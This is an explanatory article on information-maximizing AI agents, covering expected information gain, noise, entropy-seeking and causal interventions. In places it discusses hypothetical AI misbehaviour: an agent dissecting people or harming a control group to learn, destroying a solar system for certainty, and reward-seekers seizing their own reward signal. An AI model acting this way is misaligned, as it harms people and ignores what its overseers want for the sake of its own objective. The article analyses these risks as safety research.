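# Drastic and destructive experiments by agents that maximize information gain

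## What an information-maximizing agent is, and the worry about its experiments

An information-maximizing agent is a decision-maker whose only goal is to learn about the world it acts in. It gets no reward for finishing a task or pleasing a user, and it chooses each action for what it expects to learn from the outcome. AI theorists have defined such agents exactly, using a measure of learning that statisticians have used to choose experiments since the 1950s. These agents are worrying because some of the most informative experiments on a system damage it, and an agent that values only information seems to have no reason to avoid them.

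Suppose a machine is running inside a closed steel case, and an agent must find out how it works. The agent can count the turns of the output shaft and measure the heat of the case, or it can cut the case open and take the machine apart. Watching does no harm, but many mechanisms could turn the shaft in the same way, so the agent may watch for a long time without learning which one is inside. Taking the machine apart quickly reveals the mechanism and stops it from running. The owner would mind that, but the agent compares the two options only by how much it would learn from each.

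### The agent and its environment

Theorists describe the situation as a loop in which the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation. The environment is everything outside the agent, which in the example means the machine, the workshop and anyone standing in it. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far, and a policy is a rule that fixes the next action for every possible history. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) sets out its agents in this form.

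The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a set of possible environments, called a hypothesis class. Each hypothesis gives the probability of every observation after every sequence of actions. One hypothesis about the machine might describe a train of gears and another a belt drive.

The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis. These probabilities are called the prior before an observation and the posterior after it. The agent calculates the posterior using Bayes's rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they sum to one. If the observation was impossible under a hypothesis, the posterior probability of that hypothesis is zero.

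In the theoretical work, the class is usually enormous. Leike and Hutter use roughly every environment that a computer program could simulate, and give more prior weight to environments with shorter descriptions. The theory also assumes that the true environment is in the class.

### Measuring what an action teaches

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a probability distribution, measured in bits. If w(ν) is the probability that the agent gives to hypothesis ν, the entropy of its beliefs is

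H(w) = − Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν)

with the sum running over all hypotheses. An agent that is certain has an entropy of zero. Two equally likely hypotheses make one bit, and each doubling of their number adds another.

Suppose a prize is hidden in one of eight boxes, each equally likely, so the entropy is 3 bits. The agent asks whether the prize is in one of the first four boxes. Either answer leaves four boxes and 2 bits of entropy, so the agent gains 1 bit. It can find the prize with three such questions.

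If the agent instead opens a single box, it has a 1/8 chance of finding the prize and gaining all 3 bits. With probability 7/8 the box is empty, seven boxes remain, and the entropy falls only to about 2.81 bits, a gain of 0.19. The average gain is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits. This is about half the average gain from asking the question, even though only opening a box could end the search immediately.

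This average is the expected information gain: the average drop in the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true that it expects from an action. For an action a with possible observations e,

expected information gain of a = H(prior) − Σ P(e | a) × H(posterior after e)

The probability P(e | a) averages the predictions of all the agent's hypotheses, weighted by its prior. The agent therefore relies on a forecast of its own learning, and a poor prior can make that forecast inaccurate.

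A single observation can leave the agent more uncertain than before. If an agent is 99% sure of the gear train and then sees something that brings it to fifty-fifty, its entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. However, the expected reduction in entropy, averaged over all the observations the agent thinks possible, is never negative. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) measures the gain from a single step as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. This gain is never negative, even for one observation, and in the gear train example it is 2.3 bits. The two measures have the same expected value, so the agent makes the same choices whichever one it maximizes.

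*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) expresses the same expected gain as the average divergence between each hypothesis's prediction and the agent's combined prediction from all hypotheses. An action's expected gain is therefore high when hypotheses the agent has not ruled out disagree about its outcome, and zero when all hypotheses make the same prediction.

Suppose the machine could have any of eight equally likely mechanisms, and the motion of its shaft shows only which of two groups of four the mechanism belongs to. Watching the machine yields 1 bit, no matter how long the agent watches, because the mechanisms within each group look the same from the outside. Opening the case yields all 3 bits. These numbers are made up for the example, and with a different machine, watching could yield more than opening the case.

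### From a measure of experiments to an agent

The measure is much older than the agents that maximize it. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and a prior distribution over the unknown quantities. He meant it for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world rather than to serve a decision. Half a century later Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, wrote that, setting experimental costs aside, choosing an experiment usually means maximizing some measure of information, though statisticians did not all agree on which measures qualify. Leaving out costs is fairly harmless in a laboratory, because the measure only ranks the candidate experiments, and a person with a budget, and perhaps an ethics committee, decides which of them to run.

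An information-maximizing agent turns the ranking into a goal. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) credits the idea to Storck and colleagues (1995) and to later papers by Laurent Orseau, a French computer scientist. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed the agent as a model of intelligence in its own right.

Orseau started by criticizing reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect rewards. Its theoretical ideal is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a reward-maximizer with unlimited computing power. Orseau objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous, because some "teacher" has to define the rewards, and that it can settle into suboptimal behavior. His own agent's goal was to explore its world entirely, which requires no teacher.

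Orseau gave two further reasons in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published as *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. First, an ordinary reward-seeker has to divide its time between exploiting what it knows and exploring for something better, while a knowledge-seeker does both at once because exploring is how it gains knowledge. Second, a reward-seeker may cheat by seizing control of its own reward signal, but a knowledge-seeker cannot plant new knowledge for itself to find, since it already knows what it planted. Ring and Orseau had compared four kinds of agent that could rewrite their own inputs in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, and argued that all but the knowledge-seeker would do so constantly.

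These are advantages for a designer, but removing the teacher also removes the usual way for a person to mark an outcome as bad.

The definition changed between the early and later papers. Ring and Orseau's agent tries to discard as many hypotheses as it can, by making the total prior probability of the environments still consistent with its history as small as possible. This works when every action has one fixed result, but when chance plays a part, the agent can mistake noise for information. Orseau pointed out this defect in the MIRI interview. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed this defect in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by making expected information gain the goal. They also showed that their agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

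Researchers have called both versions "knowledge-seeking agents", but it is clearer to use the name only for the 2013 version, a Bayesian agent whose only goal is to maximize expected information gain over its horizon. The earlier version is an entropy-seeking agent, which seeks observations it cannot predict, whether or not it learns anything from them.

The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts information. In Leike's formulation, the agent maximizes the expected drop in the entropy of its beliefs between now and some future step m. It compares whole policies, so it does not always take the most informative next action. An agent with a long enough horizon will spend ten steps fetching a saw, learning nothing from any of them, if it expects to learn more overall by then opening the case.

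With an infinite horizon, the total information gain can grow without limit. One remedy is to discount later information. For example, if the agent halves the value of information with each step of delay, 2 bits at the next step are worth 1 bit now. The other remedy is to use a prior with finite entropy, which limits how much there is to learn.

Nobody can build the agent in this pure form, because no program can compute the best policy exactly for a hypothesis class as large as Leike and Hutter's. They proved that a program can approach a nearly optimal policy in the limit, but it can't tell when it has come close. Designers more often use expected information gain as one part of an agent that also pursues rewards. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) recommends knowledge-seeking as a principled way to explore environments in which rewards are sparse. BayesExp, an agent that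 Tor Lattimore designed and Leike describes, explores when the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold and collects rewards the rest of the time. Rewards can discourage such hybrids from running harmful experiments, so the worry is clearest for an agent that has no rewards.

### The worry, stated as an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander illustrated this worry in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a reply to Elon Musk's proposal to make AI safe by making it "maximally curious". Alexander observed that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm as a result. He doubted that leaving human society intact is an efficient way to study people. He suggested that an AI might learn more by dissecting a few thousand people and then running simulations, or by letting half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered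 as a control group. Similarly, a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *curiosity as a solution to agi alignment* wrote that a curious AI might want to know what happens when it pokes us.

Critics of curious AI have a second complaint, which is easy to confuse with this one. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal because happy, healthy and free humans are an inefficient use of resources for producing truths. In that case, the AI harms people because they are in the way of something it would rather build, and it need not study them at all. Alexander's post also includes this idea, with an AI that takes the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. The worry about experiments is narrower because it concerns harm caused by the act of finding something out.

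The worry can be set out in four steps:

1. Some harmful experiments have more expected information gain than any harmless alternative.
2. The objective counts no harm to others.
3. Nothing else in the objective rules such experiments out.
4. So an agent able to carry them out will do so.

The first step is a claim about the world and about what the agent does not yet know. It is more demanding than it looks because the harmful experiment has to provide more information than any harmless alternative within the agent's horizon, including watching for longer or running a series of mild tests.

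The second step concerns whether any term in the formula falls when somebody gets hurt. The third is broader, because an objective with no term for harm might still steer the agent away from some harmful acts for other reasons. For instance, if an experiment wrecked the agent's own sensors, the agent would lose the information they would have provided.

The conclusion depends on the agent being a maximizer, which chooses the plan with the highest score even if the lead is only a hundredth of a bit. It also depends on the agent being able to carry out the plan. An agent that has no saw and no means of getting one will not open the case.

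### Drastic and destructive experiments

Most of the experiments that cause concern are interventions. An intervention sets part of a system to a chosen value, whereas passive observation only records what the system does on its own. Two kinds of intervention need separate names.

A drastic experiment pushes a system far outside its ordinary range, for example by running a machine at three times its rated speed. If the machine survives, the agent can slow it down again and keep observing it as before.

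A destructive experiment is one after which nobody can observe the system in its former state. A crash test is both drastic and destructive, but an experiment can be destructive without being violent. If a technician patiently dissolves the glue in a one-of-a-kind mechanism and cannot put it back together, the experiment is destructive even though no part was strained.

Neither "drastic" nor "destructive" means "harmful". Blowing up a barren asteroid may hurt nobody, while withholding a medicine from a control group can kill people even though it only lets each patient's illness take its usual course.

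The two kinds of experiment also enter the agent's calculation differently. A drastic experiment that leaves the system intact doesn't prevent any later observations, so its expected information gain adds to whatever the agent can learn afterwards. A destructive experiment uses up its subject, so the agent loses whatever it could still have learned from the running machine. An agent with a long enough horizon has to subtract that loss, in bits, from what it learns by opening the case.

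## Surprise, noise and uncertainty that can be learned away

The older entropy-seeking agent prefers chaotic experiments simply because their results are hard to predict. For example, it would favor running a machine at three times its rated speed because the machine may hold together, seize up or throw parts across the workshop. Although an unpredictable result seems to carry more information than a predictable one, the knowledge-seeking agent mostly does not prefer experiments just because they are chaotic. The exception depends on which hypotheses it considers.

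### Two sources of unpredictability

In the theory, ξ is the agent's combined forecast, the weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions. The entropy of this forecast, H(ξ), measures how unpredictable the result is to the agent. Part of that unpredictability is noise, which would remain even if the agent knew the true hypothesis. The rest is learnable uncertainty. It exists because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, and evidence can remove it.

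Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis about software for testing such agents, traces noise and uncertainty to the two factors in the forecast:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

Here ν(e) is the probability that hypothesis ν assigns to observation e. The world that ν describes is noisy if ν(e) lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the agent is unsure whether ν is true if w(ν) does.

The split can also be made in bits, starting from the expected gain written as an average divergence:

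expected information gain = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)]

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, and summing the two parts separately gives

expected information gain = H(ξ) − Σ w(ν) H(ν)

where H(ν) is the entropy of the observation that ν predicts. The term after the minus sign is the noise the agent expects, averaged over its hypotheses. The gain is whatever unpredictability remains after subtracting it.

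Three actions show the difference. The agent can toss a coin that it knows to be fair. It can flip a switch that lights a lamp under one of two equally likely wirings and leaves it dark under the other. Or it can toss a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. In all three cases the agent gives each result a probability of one half.

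| Action | Entropy of the forecast | Noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss the fair coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Flip the switch | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Toss the biased coin | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The agent learns nothing from the fair coin because it has no rival hypotheses about it. Trying the switch once tells the agent which wiring is right, since each wiring allows only one result. A toss of the biased coin gives the agent some information but doesn't settle the bias, because the result would be uncertain even if the agent knew the bias. A second toss has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits, and the total can never exceed 1 bit, because there are only two hypotheses.

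The formula doesn't take into account how large or violent the results are. If we replace the lamp with a dam that holds under one hypothesis and bursts under the other, the experiment is still worth 1 bit. Variance measures how far apart the possible results are on some scale, such as money or deaths, while entropy depends only on their probabilities. The agent therefore neither prefers nor avoids high-variance outcomes as such.

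The original idea is partly right, because the gain can never exceed H(ξ). An action with a fully predictable result yields no information, so the agent has to look for results it cannot predict. But H(ξ) is only an upper limit. The agent learns nothing from setting off a demolition charge if all its hypotheses give the same odds for where the rubble will fall.

However, the knowledge-seeking agent does not penalize noise. It values an experiment that yields 1 learnable bit amid a thousand bits of noise exactly as much as a clean experiment that yields 1 bit. Some other objectives do penalize noise. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* describes active inference, a theory of perception and action that comes partly from brain research. One version of the theory's objective contains the same information gain but subtracts the noise in the agent's observations. An agent with that objective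 would prefer not to toss the fair coin, while the knowledge-seeking agent is indifferent between tossing it and doing nothing.

### The entropy-seeking agent and the noisy tile

An entropy-seeking agent maximizes the entropy of the forecast without subtracting anything. On the first try, it values the fair coin, the switch and the biased coin equally. Over ten tries, it assigns 10 bits to the fair coin, about 5.7 to the biased coin and only 1 to the switch, because the switch is predictable after the first flip. The knowledge-seeking agent ranks them in the opposite order, since it would gain 1 bit from the switch, just under 1 from the biased coin and 0 from the fair coin. Orseau said in his MIRI interview that an entropy-seeker might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could call this self-delusion.

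Aslanides built this situation in a simulated maze of ten by ten tiles. The agent could move one tile at a time and sense only whether the neighboring tiles were walls. A dispenser somewhere in the maze gave a reward 75% of the time, though the agents in this test did not seek rewards. Next to the starting point, Aslanides put a tile that produced random observations, drawn from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected to see by exploring.

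Aslanides compared three agents that differed only in what they maximized. One maximized information gain, and the other two were entropy-seekers he called "Shannon" and "Square". The Shannon agent scores an observation by the negative logarithm of its forecast probability, so a one-in-1,024 observation scores 10 bits. The Square agent uses the negative of the probability itself, so every score is between −1 and 0. In his standard setup, which *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* also used, each agent planned six steps ahead, and he averaged the results over 50 runs.

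Both entropy-seekers stopped exploring to watch the noisy tile, while the information-seeker ignored it and explored the maze. Aslanides had designed the maze to trap the entropy-seekers, so the result shows that they can fail badly, but not that they usually do.

A second experiment is a better guide to ordinary conditions because it had no special noise source. The only randomness was in the dispenser's payouts. Aslanides ran it with two hypothesis classes. In one, the agent knew the whole maze except the dispenser's location. In the other, it had to learn about every tile separately, including where the walls were. The table gives the average percentage of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps, with the standard deviation across runs.

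| Agent | Only the dispenser's location unknown | Every tile unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77 ± 21 | 99 ± 1 |
| Entropy-seeking (Square) | 66 ± 27 | 87 ± 8 |
| Entropy-seeking (Shannon) | 66 ± 30 | 73 ± 10 |

The information-seeker came first both times, but its lead was modest when only the location was unknown, and the runs varied widely. In that version, an entropy-seeker that found the dispenser stayed there, because the random payouts were the only unpredictable thing left. Once the information-seeker had nothing left to learn, every action was worth zero to it. The program broke ties at random, so the agent wandered and happened to visit more tiles. An information-seeker that expects to learn nothing from any action is likewise indifferent between destroying something and sparing it.

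The Shannon agent's poor score in the right-hand column probably has a more technical cause. The planning program requires a maximum possible score for an observation, but the Shannon score has no upper limit. Aslanides thought that this led the agent to seek out extremely improbable events.

### What counts as noise depends on the hypotheses

The information-seeker ignored the noisy tile because its hypotheses agreed about the tile but disagreed about other parts of the maze. If the agent had also considered hypotheses that each specified the exact sequence of observations on the tile, every observation there would have ruled out some of them, so watching the tile would have counted as learning.

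The same is true of an explosion. If it throws out a single shard that is equally likely to land in any of 1,024 squares of a field, the forecast has an entropy of 10 bits. If every hypothesis treats the landing place as random, all 10 bits are noise and the expected gain is zero. If the hypotheses are instead 1,024 deterministic worlds, each of which fixes a different square, the forecast is the same but there is no noise, so the expected gain is 10 bits. If the agent gives half its probability to the chance hypothesis and spreads the other half evenly over the deterministic worlds, the expected gain is 5 bits.

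An agent may be right to use deterministic hypotheses. In classical physics, flaws in the casing and the exact shape of the charge determine where the shard lands, so the landing place is evidence about both. This evidence is trivial, but the formula gives a bit of information about a flaw in the steel the same weight as a bit about how the machine works.

The very large class that Leike and Hutter use contains both chance worlds and deterministic ones. Their prior favors short descriptions, but this doesn't remove the problem. A program that specifies one landing place needs about 10 extra bits, so it gets only about 1/1,024 of the weight of a program without those bits. There are 1,024 of these longer programs, one for each square, and together they have about as much weight as the single shorter program.

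These bits can still run out. Suppose that half of the agent's prior is on worlds that fix where the first shard lands, including a quarter on worlds that also fix the second, an eighth on worlds that also fix the third, and so on. When the first shard lands, the worlds that fixed a different square are ruled out, and their weight shifts to the worlds that fixed the right one. The shares that matter for later explosions therefore stay the same. The expected gains are 5 bits, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the total never exceeds 10. Any prior with finite entropy limits the total in this way.

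So chaos is worthless only to an agent whose hypotheses already treat the details as chance. It has some value to an agent that gives weight to deterministic worlds, and more value the more weight they have. If every hypothesis is deterministic, noise is always zero, the expected gain equals H(ξ), and the information-seeker and the entropy-seeker (in its Shannon form) are the same agent.

Even this agent has no special reason to prefer explosions. Any source of unpredictable detail would satisfy it, and a detuned television shows it new static every second, while a machine can blow up only once. The most likely failure is that the agent watches static and learns nothing useful. An explosion may still be worth more if rival theories about the casing predict that it will break in different ways. In that case the agent values the explosion as a test of those theories, and the scatter of the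 debris gives it no special value.

Limits on computing power make the scatter even less valuable. No real machine can keep track of every possible flaw in a casing and calculate the flight of each shard. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) distinguishes the structure that an observer with a fixed computing budget can find in data, which it calls epiplexity, from what looks random to that observer. Uniformly random data has a lot of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any longer one. An agent rewarded for finding this kind of structure would gain almost nothing from debris that nobody could feasibly predict.

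Designers also have to estimate information gain, and a bad estimate can make the agent attracted to noise again. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) points out that the estimate requires a posterior over possible environments, which takes a lot of computation to maintain when the agent learns from images or controls a robot. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, reaches a similar conclusion and reports that simpler methods, which assume a deterministic world, steer agents toward the most random areas. An agent designed to seek information may therefore behave like an entropy-seeker.

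### Gaining information and being certain

Expected information gain is the expected drop in an agent's uncertainty. When the unknown thing is fixed, an agent that maximizes this gain acts to become as certain as possible. Its initial uncertainty is the same whichever action it takes, so the action with the greatest expected gain also leaves the least expected uncertainty. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (2020) describes the goal as choosing actions that gain information and so lower the entropy of the agent's beliefs.

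The two goals come apart when the agent is uncertain about the current state of something that its own actions can change. In that case

uncertainty left at the end = uncertainty about the new state before looking − information gained by looking

and the agent can reduce the left-hand side without learning anything, by making the new state more predictable.

Suppose workers in a workshop start and stop eight machines at unpredictable times. Each machine is equally likely to be running or idle, so an agent that doesn't know which are running has 8 bits of uncertainty. Inspecting four machines gives it 4 bits of information and leaves 4 bits of uncertainty. Cutting the power stops all eight and leaves no uncertainty, but inspecting them afterwards gives the agent no information because it already knows they are idle. An agent that minimizes uncertainty about the machines would therefore cut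 the power, while one that maximizes information gain would inspect them.

In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a much larger version of this example. He imagines an AI that understands curiosity as knowing the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. Such an AI might destroy the solar system, since it could be completely sure of every fact about an empty one. This is a sound objection to making certainty about the present state a goal, but it does not apply to the knowledge-seeking agent, which is uncertain about which environment it has been in all along. If that agent did not know whether anything lived under the ice of Europa, vaporizing Europa without looking would destroy the evidence and leave the question open.

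Alexander's point was about training, though, so an exact definition does not resolve it. He argued that people who reward an AI for acting curious cannot tell which version of curiosity it has acquired. An AI that seeks certainty and one that seeks information would both send probes to Neptune's moons, and would behave differently only once destroying something had become easier than inspecting it.

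Orseau warned of a similar confusion in the MIRI interview. If knowledge-seeking meant learning to predict all possible futures, the agent might jump into a trap where its observations were the same whatever it did. It would then predict perfectly without learning anything more about the world outside the trap. Orseau and colleagues proved that the actual knowledge-seeking agent gives such a jump no value.

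Experiments with simple learning agents have produced the same contrast. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, built a simulation with two rooms, one empty and one containing two moving particles. The agent saw only a small area around itself, and it could stop any particle within view by tagging it. The researchers compared three objectives:

- An agent that minimized surprise in its own observations often hid in the empty room.
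- An agent that maximized information gain about the state of the rooms found the particles and watched them, but did not stop them.
- An agent that tried to keep the state of the rooms both known and unchanging found the particles and stopped them.

The researchers favored the agent that froze its surroundings because they wanted agents that learn to control their environment. The agent also gathered information, but only to reach a state where it had nothing left to track.

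Rhinehart and colleagues also call minimizing the entropy of the agent's beliefs equivalent to maximizing information gain about the state. The two are equivalent for a single observation of the world as it stands, but not over a series of actions, because earlier actions can make the state more or less predictable before the agent observes it.

An agent that maximizes information about the current state can create uncertainty in order to remove it. Each time it thoroughly shuffles a deck of cards and reads off the order, it gains about 226 bits, and it can repeat this indefinitely. It could also scramble a workshop and then take an inventory. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from this if its hypotheses treat the shuffle as random, because the order of the cards is then no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

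## When acting teaches more than watching

Some hypotheses about a system make the same predictions about everything it does on its own and differ only on how it would respond to interference. An agent can never tell these apart by watching, which is the most basic reason for an information-maximizing agent to intervene. But it can answer many questions about causes by watching, and once it has learned enough, it can predict the results of experiments it never runs.

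### Causes that look the same from outside

Suppose a panel has two lamps, A and B. Every second they are either both on or both off, with equal probability. The agent assigns a probability of one half to A controlling B and one half to B controlling A. It gains 0 bits about the direction of control by watching, because every sequence of flashes is equally likely under both hypotheses.

Now suppose the agent can hold lamp A on, overriding whatever usually controls it. If A controls B, then B will be on too. If B controls A, then B will still be on half the time.

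| With A held on | B is on | B is off |
|---|---|---|
| A controls B | 1 | 0 |
| B controls A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The agent's forecast | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The entropy of the forecast is

−3/4 log₂ 3/4 − 1/4 log₂ 1/4 = 0.811 bits

Some of the 0.811 bits is noise. The noise is 0 bits if A controls B and 1 bit if B controls A, so the expected noise is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 bits. The expected information gain is 0.811 − 0.5, or about 0.31 bits.

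Averaging the gain over the two possible results gives the same number. With probability 1/4, lamp B is off, which proves that B controls A and gains the full 1 bit. With probability 3/4, it is on, which raises the probability that A controls B only to 2/3, a gain of 0.08 bits. The weighted average is 0.31 bits. Repeating the test raises the expected total to 0.55 bits after two tries and 0.99 after ten.

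A hidden common cause could also explain a correlation between A and B. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) cites the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated, either one causes the other or something else causes both. If the agent adds this third hypothesis and gives all three equal weight, holding A on gains 0.25 bits. However often the agent repeats this test, it can't tell a hidden cause from B controlling A, because A doesn't affect B in either case. To distinguish them, the agent has to switch B as well.

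Researchers draw causal hypotheses as graphs, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they have the same implications about which variables are unrelated and which become unrelated once the values of others are known. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (Zhang, Dong and Huan, 2025) explains that, under standard assumptions, passive data can identify a causal structure's Markov equivalence class, but not which graph in that class is correct.

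Suppose A and C are each linked to B but not to each other, and the four ways of drawing the two arrows are equally likely, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. Three of the graphs are the chain A → B → C, the same chain reversed, and the fork A ← B → C. In all three, A and C are correlated, but the correlation vanishes among cases with the same value of B, so these correlations can't distinguish the three graphs. In the fourth graph, the collider A → B ← C, A and C are unrelated until the agent looks only at cases with the same B. For example, if a lamp lights when either of two switches is on, and it is lit while one switch is off, the other switch must be on.

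Watching for long enough shows whether the graph is a collider, which provides 0.81 bits of information on average. Watching longer can't provide the remaining 1.19 bits, but the agent can get them by setting B repeatedly and noting whether A, C or both respond.

More data doesn't help if it all comes from the same ordinary conditions. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image-recognition networks to judge whether a certain handwritten digit was 5 or more. In every training picture, digits of 5 or more were reddish and lower digits were greenish. After training on 60,000 pictures, the networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks departed from the intended rule 26% of the time, because they had learned to use color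 instead of shape. The researchers also proved that, in the worst case, any method limited to passive data makes this kind of error, however much data it has.

### How many experiments identify a structure

In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012), Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines calculated how many experiments an investigator needs to find every causal link among N variables. If each experiment randomizes one variable, N − 1 experiments are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. If an experiment can randomize any number of variables at once, the number is log₂(N) + 1, rounded down. For 1,000 variables, this reduces the number of experiments from 999 to 10.

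Testing many pairs of variables together reduces the number of experiments needed. Randomizing one variable of a pair, but not the other, shows whether the first influences the second. It hides any influence in the opposite direction, because the experimenter has replaced the first variable's usual causes. Each pair therefore needs a second test, which either randomizes the second variable instead or leaves both alone.

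With eight variables, the investigator can number them in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so these experiments test the direction of influence between every pair. But all three randomize variable 111, which hides what influences it, so the fourth and last experiment observes the variables without randomizing any of them.

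These numbers assume that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that the investigator has enough data to detect every independence without error. They are also worst cases, and colliders that show up in passive data can reduce them. The proofs don't measure how much each experiment disturbs the system. The shortest series randomizes half the variables at a time, and an agent that discounts later information has a reason to prefer it to a longer series of narrow tests. But the system has to survive each experiment for the next one to work, so none of these experiments can be destructive unless the agent has identical copies of the system.

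For biologists, cells are such copies. According to *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026), pooled genetic screens can alter the function of thousands of genes in a single experiment.

### Choosing interventions by expected information gain

*Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) describes two main aims in research on choosing causal experiments. One is to guarantee a complete answer with as few resources as possible. The other is to get the most information from a fixed amount of resources, which is closer to what the knowledge-seeking agent does.

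Zhang and colleagues' program plans a whole series of interventions to maximize the expected information gain about a question that the user chooses. In one test, the question was how setting one variable in a six-variable network would affect two others. Another version of the program, designed to learn all the network's parameters, gained more information about them but did substantially worse on the question, because it used interventions on parts of the network that had little to do with the answer. Like this second version, a knowledge-seeking agent tries to learn the whole model, so it has a reason to interfere with things that nobody asked about.

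Cooper and Velasquez trained a small language model to propose interventions. In a five-variable simulation, its median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard method that maximizes estimated information gain one step at a time. The program was given which variables influenced which, and only had to learn the strength and form of each influence. It directed 99.8% of its interventions at the causes of colliders, which are variables with several causes whose effects are hard to separate. The information gain per intervention fell about 500-fold during training, so most of the learning came early.

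Other methods also account for lost reward. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) describes a program that estimates the reward lost and the information gained from each intervention, then picks the one with the lowest ratio of loss to information. An agent that values only information has no lost reward to weigh against what it learns.

Most of these results come from simulations. Real interventions are cheap and plentiful in genomics, but *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) reports that researchers still choose them largely by convenience or ease of interpretation.

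### When watching is enough

The two lamps are a hard case because they change at the same instant and match perfectly. If B always changed a moment after A, and the agent considered only the two original hypotheses, it would gain the full 1 bit from seeing a single change.

Noise can also reveal which variable is the cause. Suppose A is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and B is A plus a coin toss that adds 0 or 1. The scatter in B is the same for every value of A, but the scatter in A depends on B, since A has only one possible value when B is 1 or 4 and two when B is 2 or 3. If B were the cause, the noise in A would have to disappear when B is 1 or 4. An agent that assumes noise does not depend on the cause can therefore infer from observation alone that A causes B. If its hypotheses also allow noise that depends on the cause, observation alone cannot rule out that B causes A.

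An accident, such as a broken wire or a power cut, can set a variable as an experiment would, without any action by the agent. Khanzadeh and colleagues imitated such accidents in another set of pictures by giving one digit in ten a random color. When the networks trained on enough of these pictures, their error on edited digits fell to 3%, although they still learned only from passive data.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked adults to find out which of four objects switched on a machine, and whether any one of those was enough or all of them had to be present. There were 32 possible answers, or 5 bits. In the version that required all of them, 69% of the people who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests. Since both groups saw the same evidence, the gap reflects how people learn.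 An ideal Bayesian agent would learn as much from watching the tests as from choosing them, provided it knew that somebody had placed the objects deliberately.

An agent that already knows the causal structure can even estimate the size of an effect from passive data. To do this, it has to compare cases that match on the right variables, usually the common causes. Without that correction, its estimate can be badly wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a casino, invented by Bareinboim and colleagues, in which hidden factors affect both a player's choice of machine and the chance of winning. Players who choose for themselves win 15% of the time on either machine, but they would win 30% if someone assigned the machines.

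In easier settings, an agent can learn the same thing by watching, only more slowly. *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (2026) compared a language-model agent that switched factors on and off with one that only observed. The agent that acted needed 2.95 queries on average to identify the cause, compared with 5.29 for the observer.

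Watching can also be faster, because a wide stream of observations may carry more bits than a narrow test. Suppose a workshop has forty sealed machines with unrelated designs, each worth 1 bit to watch and 3 bits to open, like the machine in the steel case. Watching the whole room yields 40 bits, while opening one machine yields only 3, so the agent should watch first. Afterwards, opening each machine would still yield 2 bits that watching can't provide, or 80 bits in all, so the agent still has a reason to open them, though a weaker one than before.

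### Informative interventions can be gentle

An agent can need to intervene without needing to do damage. For example, the agent that held lamp A on put the lamp into a state it was in half the time anyway.

Khanzadeh and colleagues built a program that uses small edits to a picture to test candidate explanations for how a network reads it. The program looks for the smallest edit on which the candidates disagree, measured by distance from the original picture, then discards those that the result contradicts. On average it needed 13.6 edits per picture, with a total size of 4.0, while random edits needed a total size of 33.9 to reach the same point. Small edits therefore lost no information within the range the researchers had set. Outside that range, the candidates could still disagree about almost anything, and small edits would not resolve the disagreement.

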